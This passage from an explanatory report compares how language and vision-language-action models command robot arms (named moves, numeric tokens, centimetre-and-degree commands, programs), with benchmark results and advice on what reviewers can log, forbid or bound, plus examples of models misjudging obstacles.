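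Even plainly named moves need a convention that defines their direction and distance. The directions refer to the camera images, and the prompt instructs the model to choose MV_FWD when the target is near the bottom of the overview image. The step is 2 centimetres when the wrist camera shows the target and 4 centimetres otherwise, so a useful log records the step length with every move.

Gemini 3.1 Pro depends more on the explanation of what each movement command does than on the command's name. When Chen and colleagues replaced the six movement words with arbitrary symbols but kept the explanation, the model performed almost as well, so using names that people can read does not reduce its performance. Without the explanation, it had to work out what the symbols did by trying them, and it succeeded in 1 of 20 episodes.

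The main test had ten tasks on real robot arms, with ten trials per task. Each task was to put one of five objects on a plate or in a bowl.

| System | Output | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Show-Harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro, no robot training | named moves | 89% |
| Show-Harness with a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model | named moves | 86% |
| RATS | program code | 57% |
| CaP-X | program code | 44% |
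| π0.5, fine-tuned | learned continuous commands | 39% |
| GR00T, fine-tuned | learned continuous commands | 35% |

The comparison probably favours the named moves. People and models recorded the 164 training demonstrations through the same interface, in 2-centimetre steps. π0.5 and GR00T learned from trajectories converted from those steps, whereas such models usually learn from smooth recordings.

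An engineer can make the arm more precise by shortening its steps, without retraining the model. A gripper that moves in 2-centimetre steps can stop up to 1 centimetre from its goal along each axis, and halving the step halves that maximum error. A 1-centimetre step raised Gemini's success rate from 60% to 82% on block stacking and peg insertion.

### Numbers with and without units

Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-0*, trained an unmodified 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to write actions as ordinary whole numbers, typically from 0 to 1,000. One step in the seven-number format might be:

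`500 500 300 500 500 500 1000`

Anyone can read these digits, but, like binned action tokens, they have no units until software applies the dataset's statistics. If vertical movement ranges from −50 to 50 millimetres, the third number means 20 millimetres down. In simulation, averaging overlapping predictions raised the success rate by about two percentage points, but a log must then include the averages as well as the model's text.

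Writing actions as numbers in text works well for controlling a robot. VLA-0, which uses this format, succeeded in 94.7% of LIBERO runs without pretraining on large robot datasets, slightly ahead of π0 with such pretraining (94.2%). However, the format does not give the numbers a physical meaning.

Yi and colleagues supply that meaning with a method called explicit action-space grounding. The model writes distances in centimetres and angles in degrees, as in this invented command:

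`0|+0.28,+0.00,+0.96,+5.00|+0.00,+0.00,+1.00,+30.00|+1.00`

The first 0 means the task is unfinished. The next field gives a direction and a distance of 5 centimetres, which works out to 1.4 centimetres along the x axis, none along y and 4.8 along z. The third field turns the gripper by 30 degrees about the z axis, and the last one opens it fully. Reading these values requires no dataset statistics.

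However, the axes are fixed to the gripper, and z points along its fingers. The same line moves the gripper down when the fingers point at the table, and sideways when they point at a person standing next to the robot. Software can convert the movement to the robot's base axes exactly, but a person reading the log also needs to know the gripper's orientation.

The model receives a wrist-camera image with these axes drawn on it, plus the measured distance to the nearest surface along z. Qwen-3.8-27B, with no robot training, succeeded in 79.4% of trials on six real tasks, such as picking up a block and closing a laptop. Without either the drawn axes or the depth information, it never succeeded.

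The VLA models that Yi and colleagues fine-tuned for comparison needed roughly 30 demonstrations per task to match this. With 50 demonstrations per task, π0.5 reached a 96.7% success rate. When the researchers changed the objects and their positions, its rate fell to 40.2%, while the untrained model's was 77.3%. The six tasks favored the untrained model, though, because Yi and colleagues chose them to measure its performance after finding that it could do them. They moved six harder tasks, on which it generally failed, to a separate group.

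After training on 30 demonstrations of each harder task, such as folding a T-shirt or hanging a cup on a peg, the model succeeded 67.2% of the time, compared with 70.0% for π0-FAST. The trained model still wrote its commands in centimetres and degrees. Physical units also made the commands transferable between arms. Without further training, a model trained on a UR3 arm did almost as well on a Flexiv arm with the same gripper (62.2%, compared with 63.9%).

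### What a reviewer can log, forbid or bound

With the gripper open and pointing down, a 2-centimetre downward movement looks like this in the four formats:

- Named move: `MV_DOWN`
- Whole numbers, with a range of −50 to 50 millimetres: `500 500 300 500 500 500 1000`
- Centimetres and degrees: `0|+0.00,+0.00,+1.00,+2.00|+0.00,+0.00,+1.00,+0.00|+1.00`
- Program, with an invented function: `move_by(z=-0.02)`

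| Format | What to log | What to forbid | What to bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named move | the word, step length and target position | any word, always or in certain places | step length, workspace |
| Whole numbers | the numbers and the dataset statistics | regions, after conversion | size and position, after conversion |
| Centimetres and degrees | the line and the gripper's pose | rotation, or any other field | distance and angle directly; position after a change of axes |
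| Program | the whole text and every call it makes | functions, by leaving them out | the values in each call, the running time |

The simplest way to forbid a movement is to leave it out of the vocabulary. Without words for rotation, the model can't command the robot to tip a full cup over a laptop, although it could still drop the cup there with RELEASE.

Named moves such as MV_LEFT also suit the hard masking described earlier for navigation robots because, unlike FAST tokens, they are complete actions with predictable effects. Chen and colleagues' interpreter instead blocks a bad move after the model has chosen it.

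Yi and colleagues mask tokens only to enforce the format, ruling out any token that would misplace a separator or omit a sign. This raised a small fine-tuned model's success rate on LIBERO from 72.7% to 83.3%. The rules don't limit the size of a movement, so a distance of +600.00 centimetres is as valid as +6.00. An engineer could easily cap each movement at 9.99 centimetres by allowing only one digit before the decimal point.

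Programs are harder to check than single commands because their effect can depend on what happens while they run. Take this invented example:

`while not in_contact(): move_by(z=-0.005)`

Each pass through the loop lowers the gripper by 5 millimetres, but a reader cannot tell from the code how many passes there will be. If the contact sensor fails, the loop does not end by itself. A call such as `find("cup")` raises a different problem because it usually relies on a neural network. A reviewer can approve every line of a program that then sends the gripper to a person's hand because the network mistook it for a cup.

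### How well general-purpose models control robots

Progress in 2026 has been fast. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best of several general-purpose models completed 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks by outputting seven-number gripper commands. Many of the models completed none. By November, general-purpose models held the top two places in a ranking of robot policies in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026), ahead of every model designed for robots. Across five benchmarks, the best policy succeeded at least 80% of the time on 43% of tasks, up from 25% of tasks three months earlier. Playground, which evaluates robot policies, says that the robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

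Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and then faced ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and task details. It could keep only the notes and code it wrote during practice. A person can read these before the robot moves, unlike the weights in which a VLA model stores what it learns from practice.

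The interface matters about as much as the model. Berman and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a cursor it could move over the gripper camera's image to find out which object was under the cursor and how far away it was. Success on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and object outlines made little difference, even though they contain similar information.

Named moves do not guarantee success. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), GPT-6 Astra selected predefined movements from text descriptions on a real two-armed robot and succeeded in 25% of trials on the easier of two tests. When it controlled the robot from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder test. Show-Harness also uses predefined movements, but its model receives new images and can correct its course after a few centimetres, which may explain much of the difference.

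Berman and colleagues also tried a mixed arrangement, in which MolmoAct proposed each action and a general-purpose model accepted, edited or replaced it. On the standard LIBERO tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview overrode MolmoAct more often than it should have. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, Mythos Preview completed a significant share.

### Speed, contact and missing moves

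General-purpose models are slow. Berman and colleagues measured 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, and estimate that keeping a legged robot upright by direct joint control takes about 83 a second. They paused the simulator while the models generated commands, so even the weak results for direct control are a best case. VLA-0, a much smaller model, ran at 4 commands a second on a desktop graphics card.

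Skipping the written reasoning before an answer would save time, but it lowered the success rate of Yi and colleagues' untrained model from 79.4% to 11.7%. Sending several moves at once also saves time. Chen and colleagues let their model do this while the gripper was far from its target, and it succeeded 96% of the time on the five plate tasks. When they forced it to do this throughout, the success rate fell to 74%.

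Code avoids part of the delay because a program runs at the robot's own speed once the model has written it. The strongest models in Berman and colleagues' tests wrote Python controllers that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. A trained controller can also handle balance while the model sends only walking speeds and turns.

Slowness is less of a problem for an arm bolted to a table, because the arm can stand still while the model works out the next command. The slow pace also gives a person a few seconds to approve or reject each command, which no one could do at 50 commands a second. But the delay hurts performance when things move. Chen and colleagues found that smaller models could beat larger ones at picking up a tennis ball, because quick corrections mattered more than precision.

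Show-Harness handles contact less well, because it has no word for pressing with 5 newtons or for gripping gently. The interpreter's formula also adds each step to the previous target, so the force builds up when something blocks the gripper. With a controller stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, four MV_DOWN commands of 2 centimetres each against an obstacle produce a push of 80 newtons, above the standard's limit of 65 for a face. A minimum height prevents this at the table top but not on a hand resting there. When a downward move falls short, the software sends the model a message that the gripper is in contact and should not go lower. This message is only advice, so protection has to come from a force limit in the controller.

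Policies can learn contact skills that nobody has named. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges describes policies from Physical Intelligence that insert a key and spread peanut butter. These policies learned from demonstrations and have no force sensors. Chen and colleagues tested their vocabulary mainly on one or two arms with simple two-fingered grippers. A hand with many joints would need far more words, or words that each stand for a whole learned skill. With the second option, a network would again produce motion that the word does not specify.

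### Readable orders, hidden reasons

A log entry of MV_LEFT records the move the model ordered, but not whether the model was heading for the cup or had mistaken a phone for it. Show-Harness also prompts the model for an explanation, but its default output format puts the decision first and "one visual sentence" of reasoning after it. The model has already committed to the move when it begins the sentence, so the sentence may justify the choice without having produced it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether changing the reasoning would change the move, although others have run such tests on policies that write plans.

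An explanation can also be clear but wrong. In one of Berman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was steering a real four-legged robot using a crosshair drawn on the camera image. It noted that a small bin was to the left of the crosshair and concluded that the way was clear. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stepped in. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast saw the target table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the glass until someone stopped it. In both cases, the models gave ordinary walking commands that would have been harmless in an empty corridor.

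Show-Harness had similar problems with its own list of permitted moves. Without a plan that listed lifting as a separate stage, the model often dragged objects across the table to the plate. When two copies of the model each controlled one arm of a pair, the arms sometimes collided, even though both copies used the same list. The collisions stopped when one model chose the moves for both arms together.

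A limit on single moves cannot prevent such failures, because the harm comes from the order of the moves or from what is nearby. Named moves make rules about order easier to write. The rule "No sideways move between GRASP and the first MV_UP" would prevent most of the dragging, and software can check it from the log alone. To check the rule "No RELEASE unless the cup is above the plate", the software also has to get the positions of the cup and the plate from a camera.
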